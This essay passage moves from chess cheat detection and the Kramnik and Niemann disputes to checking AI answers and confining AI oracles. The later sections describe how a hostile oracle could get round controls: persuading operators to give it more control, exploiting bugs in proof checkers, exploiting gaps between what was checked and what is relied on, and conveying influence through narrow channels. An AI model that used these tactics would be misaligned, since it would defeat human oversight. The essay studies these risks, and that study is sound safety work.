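Chess.com does publish the number of accounts it closes. *Fair Play Update* (2025) reports 123,000 closures in August of that year, including 16 accounts of players with chess titles. An earlier article by TarjeiJS, *100,000 Accounts Closed Per Month As Chess.com Eyes New Anti-Cheating Measures*, says closures affect 0.3% of monthly active users. At 100,000 closures a month, that implies about 33 million users. If Chess.com tested each of them once a month at FIDE's online threshold of 4.25, it would flag about 350 honest people every month. They would be a tiny share of the closures, but each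 would have to disprove an accusation without knowing how the company had reached it.

Chess.com's *Fair Play Team Estimates Cheating Rate In Titled Tuesday* covers the company's weekly prize event for titled players. Over a year, 674 players did significantly better than expected at least once, and Chess.com eventually closed the accounts of 3.6% of them for cheating in the event. It did the same to 0.7% of the 3,666 players whose results were never significantly better than expected. Players with unusually good results were therefore about five times as likely to be caught. But those percentages amount to about 24 players in the first group and 26 in the second, so roughly half of the cheats Chess.com caught had never done significantly better than expected.

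Lichess, the other large chess site, is more open about its detection tools. Users in its forum thread *Cheaters are Out of Control Today* name two of them, Irwin and Kaladin. One user understands them to be AI models that look for play typical of an engine or untypical of the player. The same user says that Chess.com has had statisticians vet its methods and has demonstrated them to titled players. That is a reasonable compromise between publishing a method that cheats could study and asking everyone to take the company's word, but players whose accounts it closes still can't check the result themselves.

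## What detection catches, misses and gets wrong

Regan's method adds up evidence over many moves, so it works best against players who take a lot of help. How much this limitation matters depends on how much a player gains from a little help. Daniel Keren measured that gain in *How Much Can a Few Engine Moves Help*, using engines in place of human players.

### What one good move is worth

Two copies of Stockfish played each other, both set to the strength of a person rated 1500. A third copy, rated 3190, could choose a few of White's moves. Each score below is an average over a million games, with a margin of error of about 0.002. The rating gains come from turning the Elo formula round,

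d = 400 × log₁₀(E / (1 − E))

and subtracting the 10 points that White already gains by moving first.

| Help for White | Expected score | Rating gain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.515 | – |
| One randomly timed move | 0.512 | none |
| Five randomly timed moves | 0.585 | about 50 |
| One well-chosen move | 0.705 | about 140 |
| Two well-chosen moves | 0.822 | about 255 |
| Four well-chosen moves | 0.907 | about 385 |

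A single randomly timed move did not help, and even five of them helped less than one well-chosen move, because most moves do not decide a game. Keren's figures show how much it matters when an adviser that can speak only once per game does so, a question Narayanan and colleagues left open.

The limits in the table are maximums. White was sometimes already winning and needed less help. With a limit of three moves, White used all three in only 44% of games.

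People would probably gain less than the engines did, because they convert advantages less reliably. From positions at move 30 with an estimated score of 0.75, the engines scored 0.81, while Lichess players rated 1500 to 1520 scored 0.64. Across all such comparisons, people scored about 0.08 less, so Keren lowers the figure for one well-chosen move from 0.71 to 0.63.

Keren calls this estimate conservative, but it may still be too high. The gap between people and engines grows with the size of the advantage, and from the best positions people gained only about half as much over an even score as the engines did. Halving the engines' gain from one well-chosen move gives a score of about 0.61, or 65 to 70 rating points. The helper also had an unusually good model of both players because it had learned from 100,000 games between the same engines. The results may not carry over to grandmasters,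 who convert advantages more reliably but leave fewer mistakes for a helper to correct.

Still, a score of 0.61 per game would bring almost one extra point over a nine-round tournament, which can easily decide a prize. The results alone would not reveal the cheating. If no games are drawn, the standard deviation of a nine-game total is 1.5 points, so an honest player often gains a point by luck.

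### Two records with the same total

An investigator who looks at the moves instead can lose information by adding them up. Suppose a player faces four positions, and Regan's model gives the chances of matching the engine as 90%, 80%, 30% and 20%. One player matches in the two easy positions and misses in the two hard ones. Another does the reverse. Both have two matches against an expected 2.2, so both get the same z-score. But the probabilities of the two records are very different:

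0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.8 ≈ 0.40

0.1 × 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.2 ≈ 0.0012

The second record is over 300 times less likely for an honest player, and the total doesn't show it.

Christian Turk and Nicholas Polson prove the general point in *Chess Signatures of Play*. If we keep the positions fixed and shuffle a player's good and bad moves among them, the match rate, the average error and Regan's z-score all stay the same. Turk and Polson therefore propose a test that keeps the moves in sequence. For each move *t*, an engine rates how difficult the position was (*c*) and how good the move was (*q*). The most important statistic is

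A = ½ Σ (cₜ₋₁ qₜ − cₜ qₜ₋₁)

If quality drops whenever difficulty rises, the two terms cancel and A is close to zero on average. Turk and Polson expect this of honest players. If changes in one tend to follow changes in the other, A moves away from zero, even when the totals are normal.

One game is weak evidence of either cheating or honest play, so a useful test has to combine many games. In a simulation with moderate help, the average A was only 0.57 standard deviations higher in assisted games than in honest ones.

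### Evidence that builds up game by game

When an investigator combines evidence from several games, checking it after each one raises the chance of a false flag. A test with a 1% false-flag rate, applied separately to each of 40 games, has a 33% chance of flagging an honest player at least once (1 − 0.99⁴⁰).

Turk and Polson avoid this by keeping a running score that starts at 1. After each game, they calculate what share of honest games would look at least as unusual, then multiply the score by a number that depends on that share.

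| Share of honest games at least as unusual | Multiply the total by |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.64 |
| 10% | 1.26 |
| 1% | 4.45 |
| about 0.1% | 17.75 |

They flag the player if the total ever reaches 100. In one simulated match with heavy assistance, the total was 2.6 after three games and 45 after the fourth. It fell below 10 by the ninth game, then rose to 173 after the tenth. Two very unusual games, the fourth and the tenth, accounted for all of the net growth, while the other eight together cut the total by almost half.

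The multipliers average no more than 1 for an honest player, so the total behaves like the money of a gambler in a fair game. A gambler who starts with 1 has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching 100. If more than 1% of gamblers reached 100 and stopped, their money alone would bring the average across all gamblers above 1, but in a fair game the average stays at 1. An investigator can therefore check the total after every game and stop at any time, and the chance of ever flagging a given honest player is at most 1%.

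The guarantee depends on two assumptions that would be hard to meet in practice. Multiplying the numbers is valid only if one game doesn't affect the next, but a player can be tired or upset for a whole tournament. The investigator also needs a large sample of the player's honest games for comparison, and Turk and Polson used 800 simulated games. A real player who has improved or changed openings since the sample was taken could look suspicious without cheating. If a player had help throughout the sample, later games played with help would look normal.

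*Chess Signatures of Play* also overstates what the guarantee covers when it says that investigators can monitor any number of players without a correction. The 1% limit applies to each player separately. Among 100,000 honest players, the test could flag up to 1,000. If 1 in 10,000 players cheats, there could be up to 100 false flags for each cheater, even if the test catches every cheater.

A stricter threshold would fix this but would take longer to reach. FIDE's in-person threshold of 5.00 corresponds to one false flag in 3.5 million, so the running total would have to reach 3.5 million instead of 100. At the average growth rate in the heavy-assistance simulation, that takes about 48 games instead of 15.

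Being able to stop at any time also reduces the test's statistical power. With moderate assistance, the test flagged 46% of cheats within 60 games. Over 60 games, a difference of 0.57 standard deviations per game adds up to 4.4 standard errors, so a single test of the average A at the end, with the same 1% false-flag rate, would have caught about 98%. Part of the loss arises because Turk and Polson score how unusual each game is without regard to direction.

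### How much help shows

Turk and Polson also varied the number of assisted moves. The player under test made 40 moves in each game, and each match had 40 games.

| Assisted moves per game | Chance of a flag during the match |
|---|---|
| Up to 5 | almost none |
| 8 | 15% |
| 12 | 79% |
| 20 | 100% |

These data are simulated. A program generated one series of numbers for the difficulty of positions and another for the quality of moves, without simulating any chess games. Turk and Polson gave the simulated cheats the pattern that their test measures, so the results show how well the test works if real cheats leave that pattern, but not whether they do. The simulated honest players include some with the average accuracy of Magnus Carlsen or Hikaru Nakamura, and the test flagged almost none of them. That is reassuring about accurate players in general, but Turk and Polson did not analyse any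 of Carlsen's or Nakamura's games.

The simulations suggest that investigators should use both kinds of test. The next table shows how often each kind rated an assisted game as more suspicious than an honest one. Random guessing would score 50%.

| Test | Help raised the player's totals | Help left the totals unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Totals | 100% | 49% |
| Order of moves | 59% | 95% |
| Both combined | 99% | 94% |

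The perfect score in the first row is a sign that the simulation is far from real chess, where a single game never separates honest players from cheats so cleanly. The pattern is still informative. Each test was poor at detecting the kind of help that the other detected easily, and the combination did almost as well on each kind as the better single test.

In Keren's study, a helper greatly improved the results by changing one or two moves per game. In Turk and Polson's simulation, help with five moves per game was still almost undetectable after 40 games. The two studies used different models of play, so their numbers aren't exactly comparable, but together they support the conclusion that help can be large enough to change results and still too small to detect.

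A rough calculation using Regan's totals gives a similar result. In the earlier example of 200 positions, the standard deviation was about 7 matches. Suppose those positions come from nine games, and the player gets one engine move per game, each in a position where they would have found the move themselves one time in five. This adds an average of 9 × 0.8 = 7.2 matches, which raises the z-score by about 1. Two moves per game would raise it by about 2. Neither increase would normally bring the z-score to even the 2.50 that FIDE requires before statistics can support other evidence.

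Evidence accumulates if the player keeps cheating. With one assisted move per game, the average score would reach 5.00 after about 215 games. Investigators have a much better chance of catching the player if they pool tournaments than if they test each one separately, but they need to allow for changes in the player's strength over such a long period.

A clean result is almost no evidence against help with a few moves. But the test flagged nearly every simulated player who had heavy assistance, so a clean result over a long match is good evidence against heavy assistance. Turk and Polson therefore go slightly too far when they warn that the absence of a flag is "emphatically not evidence of innocence".

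### Cases with physical evidence

Physical evidence, such as a phone running an engine, proves about as much whether the player used the engine for one move or thirty, and it doesn't depend on a model of how well the player should have played. Such evidence was central to some of the best-known proven cases.

FIDE's ethics commission suspended three French players for cheating at the 2010 Chess Olympiad, including the grandmaster Sébastien Feller, who was banned for two years and nine months. The case against them relied on text messages that one of them sent during the event.

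In July 2019, officials at a tournament in Strasbourg found a phone in a toilet that the grandmaster Igor Rausis had used, and he admitted using a phone during a game. FIDE banned him for six years. According to Yuri Garrett, then secretary of FIDE's Fair Play Commission, the commission had already been following Rausis for months because of Regan's statistics. Officials used the statistics to decide whom to watch, and the phone then provided the proof.

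In a more recent case that also began with a phone, Chessdom reported in October 2024 that the grandmaster Kirill Shevchenko had been caught with one at the Spanish Team Championship. FIDE revoked his grandmaster title in its final decision in 2025. He also received a three-year ban with one year suspended. The active part ended on 18 October 2026, and the suspended part remains in effect for another year.

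We can't tell from these cases how many cheats leave physical evidence, because those who leave none are much less likely to appear on a list of proven cases.

### The Niemann dispute

No such evidence settled the dispute between Magnus Carlsen and Hans Niemann. Niemann, then 19, beat Carlsen at the Sinquefield Cup in St. Louis in September 2022, and Carlsen withdrew from the tournament the next day. Three weeks later, Carlsen said he believed Niemann had cheated more, and more recently, than he had admitted. Niemann had admitted to cheating online when he was 12 and 16, but denied ever cheating in person.

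Regan examined Niemann's games from the previous two years and found no evidence that he had cheated in person. In October 2022, Chess.com said in a 72-page report that Niemann had probably cheated in more than 100 online games up to 2020, some of them in prize events. That number is the company's own estimate and is much higher than Niemann had admitted. The company also said there was no direct evidence that he had cheated against Carlsen or in any other in-person game.

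Niemann sued Carlsen, Chess.com and others for $100 million, and the parties settled in August 2023. Carlsen acknowledged that there was no determinative evidence of cheating in the game he had lost. In December 2023, FIDE's ethics commission fined Carlsen €10,000 for withdrawing without a valid reason, but cleared him of making a reckless or manifestly unfounded accusation. Nobody has established that Niemann cheated in any in-person game.

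A clean result like Regan's is more reassuring the more cheats the test would catch. Suppose 1 player in 10,000 cheats in person. If the test would catch 90% of cheats, a clean result lowers the probability that a player cheated to about 1 in 100,000. If it would catch only 10%, as might happen when cheats take very little help, the probability falls to about 1 in 11,000.

No set of moves can prove that a player chose them all without help. This is true of everyone, so it is no reason to suspect any particular player. Even an honest player cannot give an accuser that proof, and better players make more excellent moves for an accuser to suspect.

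### Kramnik's accusations

Kramnik made his suspicions public without waiting for an investigation. His social media campaign began in September 2023, according to a complaint by FIDE's Management Board, which FIDE's disciplinary decision summarises. Much of the campaign concerned Chess.com's Titled Tuesday tournaments. In May 2024, he published a list of twelve top players under the heading "2024 all Cheating Tuesdays".

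Kramnik denies that this was an accusation. He argued that publishing accurate statistics is not the same as accusing someone, that the phrase was a joke about the event in general, and that he isn't responsible for how other people interpret his posts. He also called his findings preliminary and said FIDE had ignored his offers to submit them for independent review. The Management Board considered his approach a deliberate way to imply guilt without being accountable for it.

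Readers are unlikely to take a list of names under that heading as neutral. Accurate figures can still mislead if readers don't know how often honest players produce them. The Management Board complained that some of Kramnik's measures, such as "time under 10 seconds", were undefined or ambiguous, so readers could not find this out.

FIDE's Fair Play Commission asked several experts to check the three measures Kramnik mainly relied on: winning streaks, accuracy and performance ratings. David Smerdon, a grandmaster and researcher, applied Kramnik's settings to the top 50 blitz players on Chess.com and found their streaks consistent with normal variation. This check is useful because it compares the accused with similar players. Smerdon, Regan and the statistician Jeff Sonas all objected to using accuracy or performance ratings as proof of misconduct.

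Even a well-designed measure can justify investigating a player without justifying naming them publicly. Suppose 1 online player in 200 cheats, and half of cheats score above 2.50 on a test like Regan's. The probability that a player above that score cheated is about 29%, nearly sixty times the rate among players in general. That is an excellent lead for an investigator, but publishing the names of everyone above 2.50 would expose about seven honest players for every three cheats.

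The grandmaster Daniel Naroditsky was one of the players Kramnik targeted most. According to the Fair Play Commission's complaint, Regan found no evidence of cheating in Naroditsky's Titled Tuesday games, and nobody has established that he cheated. Three people close to him described the effect of the allegations on him to FIDE or in public. The Management Board's complaint says he became deeply distressed, worried constantly about his reputation and was obsessed with proving his innocence. He died in October 2025, aged 29. The Fair Play Commission mentioned his death for context and did not suggest that the accusations had caused it.

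David Navara, a Czech grandmaster, described similar harm from Kramnik's accusations. He reported severe problems with sleep and concentration, panic attacks, suicidal thoughts in June 2024, and a rapid 68-point fall in his rating. A fall of that size means scoring about a tenth of a point less per game against players who were previously his equals. The Fair Play Commission also said that Kramnik's targets included children as young as ten.

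In July 2026, FIDE's Ethics and Disciplinary Commission found Kramnik responsible for bullying, psychological abuse, false or unjustified public accusations and failure to cooperate with the Fair Play Commission, among other violations. It dismissed other charges, including those concerning his honesty and integrity and harm to FIDE's reputation. The Fair Play Commission had asked for a four-year ban and a €25,000 fine. The Ethics and Disciplinary Commission gave him a two-year ban, with the second year suspended for a three-year probation, and 12 months of unpaid service to the chess community.

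The ruling concerned how Kramnik made his allegations, not whether his method works. FIDE says people with suspicions should report them through its confidential procedures. Confidential reporting protects innocent players during an investigation and is little burden to an accuser with good evidence. It works only if the people who receive the reports investigate them, and Kramnik maintains that FIDE and Chess.com did not.

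Kramnik has appealed FIDE's decision to the Court of Arbitration for Sport, which scheduled a hearing for 4 December 2026, according to RIA Novosti's *Стала известна дата слушаний в CAS по апелляции Крамника на решение FIDE* (2026). No ruling on the appeal appears to be public yet. He also says he is suing FIDE in Lausanne for about $675,000 in damages.

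## Answers nobody understands but a machine can check

For some chess positions, a computer can prove which moves win, even when no player understands why. Someone who doubts an oracle's intentions mainly needs this kind of proof, and can often do without understanding why the advice works.

### Working backwards from checkmate

An endgame database records, for every position with a given set of pieces, who wins with perfect play and how long the win takes. The program that builds it starts from checkmate. Suppose White has a king on b6 and a rook on h8, and Black's lone king is on b8. Black is in checkmate, so the program marks the position as lost in 0 turns. If the rook is on h1 and White is to move, White can play it to h8, so the position is won in 1 turn. If Black's king is on a8 and Black is to move, the only legal move is to b8, so the position is lost in 2 turns. If White's king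 is on c6 instead and White is to move, White can move it to b6 and win in 3 turns.

The program keeps applying two rules. A position is won if at least one move leads to a position lost for the opponent, and lost if every move leads to a position won for the opponent. When neither rule can classify any more positions, the remaining ones are draws.

Databases now cover every ending with up to seven pieces, counting the kings, except positions where castling is still possible. They hold more than 400 trillion positions in less than 20 terabytes. Databases for eight pieces are only partly finished. The longest forced win with seven pieces takes 549 moves.

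The databases contain results but no plans. John Nunn, the grandmaster whose notes on Deep Blue appeared earlier, wrote three books on endings with the help of databases. He had to work out the ideas behind the moves himself, and he couldn't explain some of the winning lines. People usually play an ending by aiming for intermediate goals, such as driving the king to the edge or winning a pawn. In a very long win, a hundred moves can pass without reaching a goal they would recognise, and often only one move keeps the win. Experts had long believed that a knight could draw against two bishops from a certain defensive set-up. In 1983, Ken Thompson's database showed that the bishops win, although it can take 66 moves.

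Nobody has to understand the 66 moves to check them. A second program can test each entry in the database against the entries for positions one move away. If a position is marked as won in 9, at least one move must lead to a position marked as lost in 8, and none to a quicker loss. If every entry passes, including the checkmates and the draws, the whole database is right, even if its author was trying to cheat. The consistency checks on engines were much weaker because they tested only a few relationships between answers.

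The second program might also have a bug. Joe Hurd dealt with this in *Formal Verification of Chess Endgame Databases* (2005) by writing the laws of chess into a theorem prover, a program that accepts a conclusion only if it follows logically from stated definitions. He then built databases for all endings with four pieces and no pawns, in which each result was a theorem about chess.

People still had to judge whether the rules in the prover were the rules of chess. The 549-move win shows how this can go wrong. The database behind it ignores the 50-move rule for claiming a draw. Its answer is correct for chess without that rule, but a tournament player who relied on it could end up with a draw.

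### Seventeen million lines

In November 2026, mathematicians received an answer of this kind to one of the most famous questions in their field, the Riemann hypothesis. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, proved it with the company's AI, Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the zeta function, which encodes how the prime numbers are distributed. It says that, apart from a known series of exceptions, every input at which the function equals zero has a real part of exactly 1/2.

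Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, points out that Alpöge posted a four-page note and 17 million lines of code instead of a paper. The code is written for Lean, the theorem prover most popular with mathematicians. Reading it at ten seconds a line would take about 24 years of full-time work.

A proof in Lean is a formal proof, which Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, defines as one checked exhaustively down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. According to Hales, people needed about 20 work-years for the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture on packing spheres, whereas Anthropic produced 13 million lines for Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. Mathematicians had already understood and accepted a proof of Fermat's theorem, but a machine checked the proof of the Riemann hypothesis before they had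 understood or accepted it.

In *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof the day after its release. They used four questions that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had published nine days earlier in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Does the formal statement match what people mean by the theorem? Does the code compile, meaning that Lean can process all of it without errors? Does the code prove that statement rather than another? And is the proof valid?

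### Whether the statement says what was meant

Only the first question needs human judgement about mathematics, and it can be hard. Buzzard gives two lines of Lean that look like Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers when n is 3 or more. But Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the formal version is false, even though Lean accepts it as a well-formed statement.

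For the Riemann hypothesis, the statement fits on one line:

∀ s ∈ ℂ: if ζ(s) = 0, s ≠ −2(n + 1) for every n = 0, 1, 2, …, and s ≠ 1, then Re(s) = 1/2

An expert can compare each part with the textbook version. The second condition removes the known exceptions, −2, −4, −6 and so on. The third excludes 1, where the function is infinite and any value the software assigns is only a convention. An expert also has to check the definition of ζ, which comes from Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) describes how people had already added both the function and the hypothesis to the library. Alpöge and Claude therefore had no chance to word the question to suit their answer, as KIberblick's *Lean-Community bestätigt den Riemann-Beweis* (2026) notes.

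For other results, even the statement is hard to check. Axiom, an AI company, announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of symmetry. The formal statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in a library written by AI, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the most intricate ones carefully. He considers the existence of the proof by far the best evidence that the statement is right. This makes sense if any errors are accidental, since a random error in a definition would probably make the theorem false and so impossible to prove. But a proof from a hostile oracle would be poor evidence, because the oracle could choose an error that made the theorem easier to prove.

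A proof can also be valid but prove less than people assume. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers written by AI. Buzzard reports that 290 of the theorems came with Lean code, and in around 38 cases the code did not state the paper's main result. OpenAI had never claimed that it did, but "checked in Lean" would mislead a reader who didn't check what the code stated.

### Checking the checkers

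Machines can settle the other three questions. In *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Sutherland (2026) compiled all 175,187 files without errors and confirmed that the proof's only unproved assumptions were Lean's three standard axioms. He also exported the proof as 62 gigabytes of raw logical steps and ran separately written checkers on it. One, nanoda, accepted the proof in 28 minutes, and another, con-leche, accepted it in just over three. Con-leche also confirmed that the theorem proved was the one stated in Mathlib.

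Using several checkers matters because any of them may be faulty, but a bug in one is unlikely to be in all the others. Joachim Breitner, who wrote the checker con-leche, explains in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that AI models had become very good at finding bugs, and in 2026 they found a number in Lean's own checker and in others. People began to worry that an AI asked for a difficult proof might exploit such a bug instead of proving the theorem. Breitner had not seen an AI try this without being told to, but a hostile oracle would have a motive to do so. Con-leche gives stronger assurance than agreement among checkers because it comes with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false theorem, provided that standard set theory is sound.

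Sutherland and Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, both ran their checks with Claude Code, a programming assistant built on the same AI that had helped to find the proof. Nobody has to rely on the assistant's report of the results, so this overlap is not alarming. Sutherland published the exported proof and instructions for repeating the checks, and by the time of the certification dozens of people had compiled the code themselves and obtained the same export.

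On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a version of about 76,000 lines, less than 1/200 of the original length. Rubinstein confirmed that it proves the same statements, and six checkers accepted it.

People have been slower to understand the proof. KIberblick wrote on 22 November that nobody had yet done so. By then, Rubinstein's guide for human readers, written with three AI systems, had reached 265 pages but still relied on 13 hypotheses it did not prove. Mathematicians can already use the Riemann hypothesis if they only need it to be true, but anyone who hopes to adapt the method to another problem has to wait for an explanation or work one out.

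### Where the curves came from

Some answers are easy to check without a theorem prover. In 2000, the United States adopted a set of elliptic curves, mathematical objects used for digital signatures. Their parameters came from numbers called seeds, which the National Security Agency (NSA) supplied without explanation. Some people suspected that the agency had tried seed after seed until it found a curve with a weakness only it knew about. According to Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026), the best available story was that Jerry Solinas, an NSA employee, had derived the seeds from a joke along the lines of "Give Bob and Jerry a raise".

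Claude found that the seeds came from drand48, an ordinary random number generator, started from the time on the computer's clock. Valsorda (2026), in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, wrote his own program to check this. Starting the generator with the time 01:52:34 UTC on 16 August 1997, for example, gives the seed of the widely used P-256 curve at the 1,842nd attempt.

A match like this could hardly be a coincidence. Two years contain about 63 million seconds, so 10,000 attempts for each second would produce some 630 billion seeds. There are about 1.5 × 10⁴⁸ possible seeds, so the chance of matching a particular one by accident is roughly 1 in 2 × 10³⁶. The match is therefore strong evidence whether or not Claude was honest, and however it found the answer. It also suggests that Solinas, though honest, misremembered.

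The match proves how the seeds were made, but not that the curves are safe. Valsorda argues that the NSA had too few possible seeds to plant a weakness. Even if it could pick any second in 1997 and 1998, and any of the first 16 usable seeds from each, it had only about a billion options. The attack that critics had described needed about 10²¹. Valsorda allowed for 16 seeds per second because about half of the usable seeds never appeared in the standards, and nobody knows why the agency skipped them. His argument rules out the attack critics described and makes other deliberate weaknesses much less plausible, but it doesn't prove that the curves have no weakness.

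### An enzyme with no known job

Few results in biology can be checked this easily. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) announced a system found in the DNA of viruses that infect bacteria. The system consists of an enzyme of a type that copies RNA into DNA, a partner gene, and a row of repeated DNA sequences like those in CRISPR, the bacterial system behind modern gene editing. According to Constantin's *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (2026), Claude agents searched for 21.5 hours without human input, examined 3,564 candidate families of partner genes, and filed 19 reports for people to review.

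Parts of the answer are easy to verify. Anyone with the DNA sequences can count the repeats, which number between 3 and 21. Anthropic's scientists also showed in the laboratory that cells make separate short RNAs from the repeats. But as of early October, they had not shown that the enzyme is active or that it works on those RNAs, and nobody knew what the system does.

No program can confirm a proposed function. If Claude suggested that the system defends one virus against another, biologists would have to disable the system, infect bacteria and see what changed, then rule out other explanations. Each experiment takes time, and a negative result might only mean that they had tested the wrong virus. For now, a plausible account of the enzyme's function would be as unproven as the engine's advice to push a pawn to h4, and biologists would have no database or second engine to check it against.

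### When a check is enough

A checker makes an answer safe to rely on only if it would reject a wrong answer from an adviser trying to fool it. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis met this test unusually well. People had fixed the question in advance, several independent programs checked the answer, and anyone with a large enough computer could repeat the checks before relying on the result. A checker can be much weaker than the oracle, because following a proof is far easier than finding one. It may also reject some correct answers, which deprives the advisee of good advice but does not deceive them.

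The check also has to cover the claim the advisee will act on. A verified theorem about a model of a bridge applies to the real bridge only as far as the model is accurate, and nobody can prove that accuracy inside Lean. Similarly, checking where the seeds came from does not establish that the curves are safe. A hostile oracle that could not get a false theorem past the checker would try to exploit the difference between what was checked and what the advisee relies on.

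Checking an answer can be risky even when the answer is correct. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, he put the code in a sandbox, an isolated part of his computer, before trying to compile it, because code written by an AI could in theory delete his files. For a similar reason, the Lean and Mathlib communities ran their checks on the exported logical steps, where hidden instructions in the source code could not affect them.

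An answer can also be correct but harmful to use. An engine may correctly recommend a forced win with bishop and knight, but a weak player who follows the advice will do worse than with a theoretical draw. A correct method for breaking a common form of encryption would be easy to check by trying it on a few messages, and passing the check would make it more dangerous to publish. Checking can only establish that an answer is true, so somebody still has to ask what will happen when people use it.

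## What the chess evidence implies for confining an oracle

Most questions people would ask an oracle have no checker like Lean or an endgame database. Containment limits what an AI can do by restricting its channels to the outside world. Its supporters hope this will make an oracle safer to consult even when nobody can check its answers. Some designs restrict only the channels, while others change what the oracle is rewarded for, which answers it may give, or how it is trained.

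### Sealing the box

*Thinking inside the box* (2012) examined several ways to control an oracle and concluded that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but would still be potentially dangerous. Roman Yampolskiy treated confinement as a computer security problem in *Leakproofing the Singularity* (2012) and proposed a protocol that might at least delay the harm.

Isolating an AI removes the risk that it acts directly, for instance over a network. This keeps people safe only if the isolation has no gaps and the AI's answers can't do harm. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) assumes perfect isolation and points out that the AI can still affect the world through its answers, perhaps by persuading people to give it more control. Chess shows this on a small scale, since an engine cannot move a piece itself but still decides games when a player follows its advice.

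Olle Häggström (2018), one of Miller's co-authors on the chess-oracle paper, considered much stricter confinement in *Strategies for an Unfriendly Oracle AI with Reset Button*. The oracle may answer only yes or no, and its operators reset it after every answer so that it remembers nothing. He concluded that a hostile oracle might still do harm in principle, but that it was unclear whether it could in practice.

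Resetting an oracle's memory is meant to prevent the strategy Aphyer tried in the first deception game, which was to give good advice until the advisee trusted the adviser. An oracle with no memory cannot tell from its own records how much trust it has earned. But the reset works only if the questions don't reveal the missing history, and in chess they always reveal it, because the position on the board is the result of every earlier piece of advice.

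### Rewarding answers that nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rourke's counterfactual oracle tackles the motive to manipulate. Occasionally, at random, an "erasure" hides the oracle's answer from everyone. An automated system then waits for the event in question, compares it with the answer and pays the oracle a reward. In all other cases, the operators switch the oracle off with a reward of zero, and only then read the answer. The reward is

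R = I × S(F, o)

Here *I* is 1 if there is an erasure and 0 otherwise, *F* is the true value and *o* is the oracle's answer. *S* is a proper scoring rule, such as −(F − o)², which means the oracle scores highest on average when it gives its honest expectation. The oracle can earn a reward only when nobody sees the answer, so it gains nothing by choosing an answer for its effect on readers.

Armstrong and O'Rourke tested this with a small neural network that forecast the profits of 26 imaginary companies. If nobody read the forecast, each company made a fixed profit. If people did read it, the profit was 70% of that amount plus 60% of the forecast. For a company with a fixed profit of 6, a published forecast of 6 leads to a profit of 7.8, so the forecast is wrong. An oracle rewarded for accurate published forecasts could forecast 10.5, which would come true only because people had read it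 (0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5). The counterfactual oracle learned to forecast 6. Its error fell to zero when its forecasts were erased unread, but not when they were published.

The answer therefore describes a world in which nobody reads it. That is a drawback for forecasting next year's profits but useful for warnings. As *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out, people who ask about future risks want predictions that stop being true once they have read them.

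The design needs a grader that the oracle cannot manipulate, and questions precise enough to grade. After an erasure, people must still do the work needed to grade the answer. If the question is whether a treatment works, somebody has to test the treatment even though nobody saw the oracle's answer. People must also not put the same question to a second oracle, since the first might anticipate this and base its answer on what they would do after reading the second oracle's answer. Most importantly, the oracle has to care about the reward its designers chose, and a hostile oracle may not.

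Miller and colleagues suggested using chess to study counterfactual oracles, and the experiment by Narayanan and colleagues happens to show how. Their participants never read any advice, because each game began just after the chosen move. An oracle could forecast a player's expected score after each candidate move. In the erased games, the organisers would play one of those moves without comment and grade the forecast against the result. The oracle would then learn how well that player plays without further help.

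But it would learn slowly. If 1% of games are erased, collecting 10,000 graded games takes a million games. Programs can play that many against one another, but people asking about drugs or economic policy cannot supply nearly as many graded cases.

### How much five bits can do

Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the low-bandwidth oracle, may choose only from a list of answers that people have approved in advance. Choosing among *n* equally likely answers conveys log₂ *n* bits of information, so a yes or no conveys 1 bit and a choice among 32 answers conveys 5.

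A typical middlegame position has about 35 legal moves, so naming one takes log₂ 35, or about 5.1 bits. An adviser that also decides when to speak conveys more, because its timing carries information too. The table assumes that the advisee makes 40 moves per game and has 35 legal options for each.

| Message | Possible messages | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| One move, at a fixed time | 35 | 5.1 |
| A warning that one of the 40 decisions matters | 40 | 5.3 |
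| One move, at a time the adviser chooses | 1,400 | 10.5 |
| Two moves, at times the adviser chooses | 955,500 | 19.9 |

Computers usually store a letter of English text in 8 bits, so even the last message takes up less room than three letters. In Keren's engine games, two well-chosen moves raised the expected score from 0.515 to 0.822. An attention signal conveys less than a move, at most 1 bit per turn, because it is either there or not. Yet attention signals gave the expert players that Poulidis and colleagues tested over 70% of the benefit of being told the move.

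A narrow channel therefore does not by itself limit an oracle's influence. Bits measure how many different messages the oracle could have sent, not how much depends on the one it sends. An expert who receives a warning works out the rest unaided, so a single bit can prompt a great deal of useful thought, or wasted thought if the warning is false. A harmful message can be just as short. The rook capture that lost the beginner a queen in the second deception game was one move from a short list.

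The best reply is that a fixed list of answers limits which harms are possible, even if narrowing the channel does not. If people could survive acting on any answer on the list, even a hostile and brilliant oracle could do no worse than pick the most harmful one. Chess moves have this property to some extent. An engine restricted to legal moves can make a player lose the game, but it can't persuade the player to do anything away from the board.

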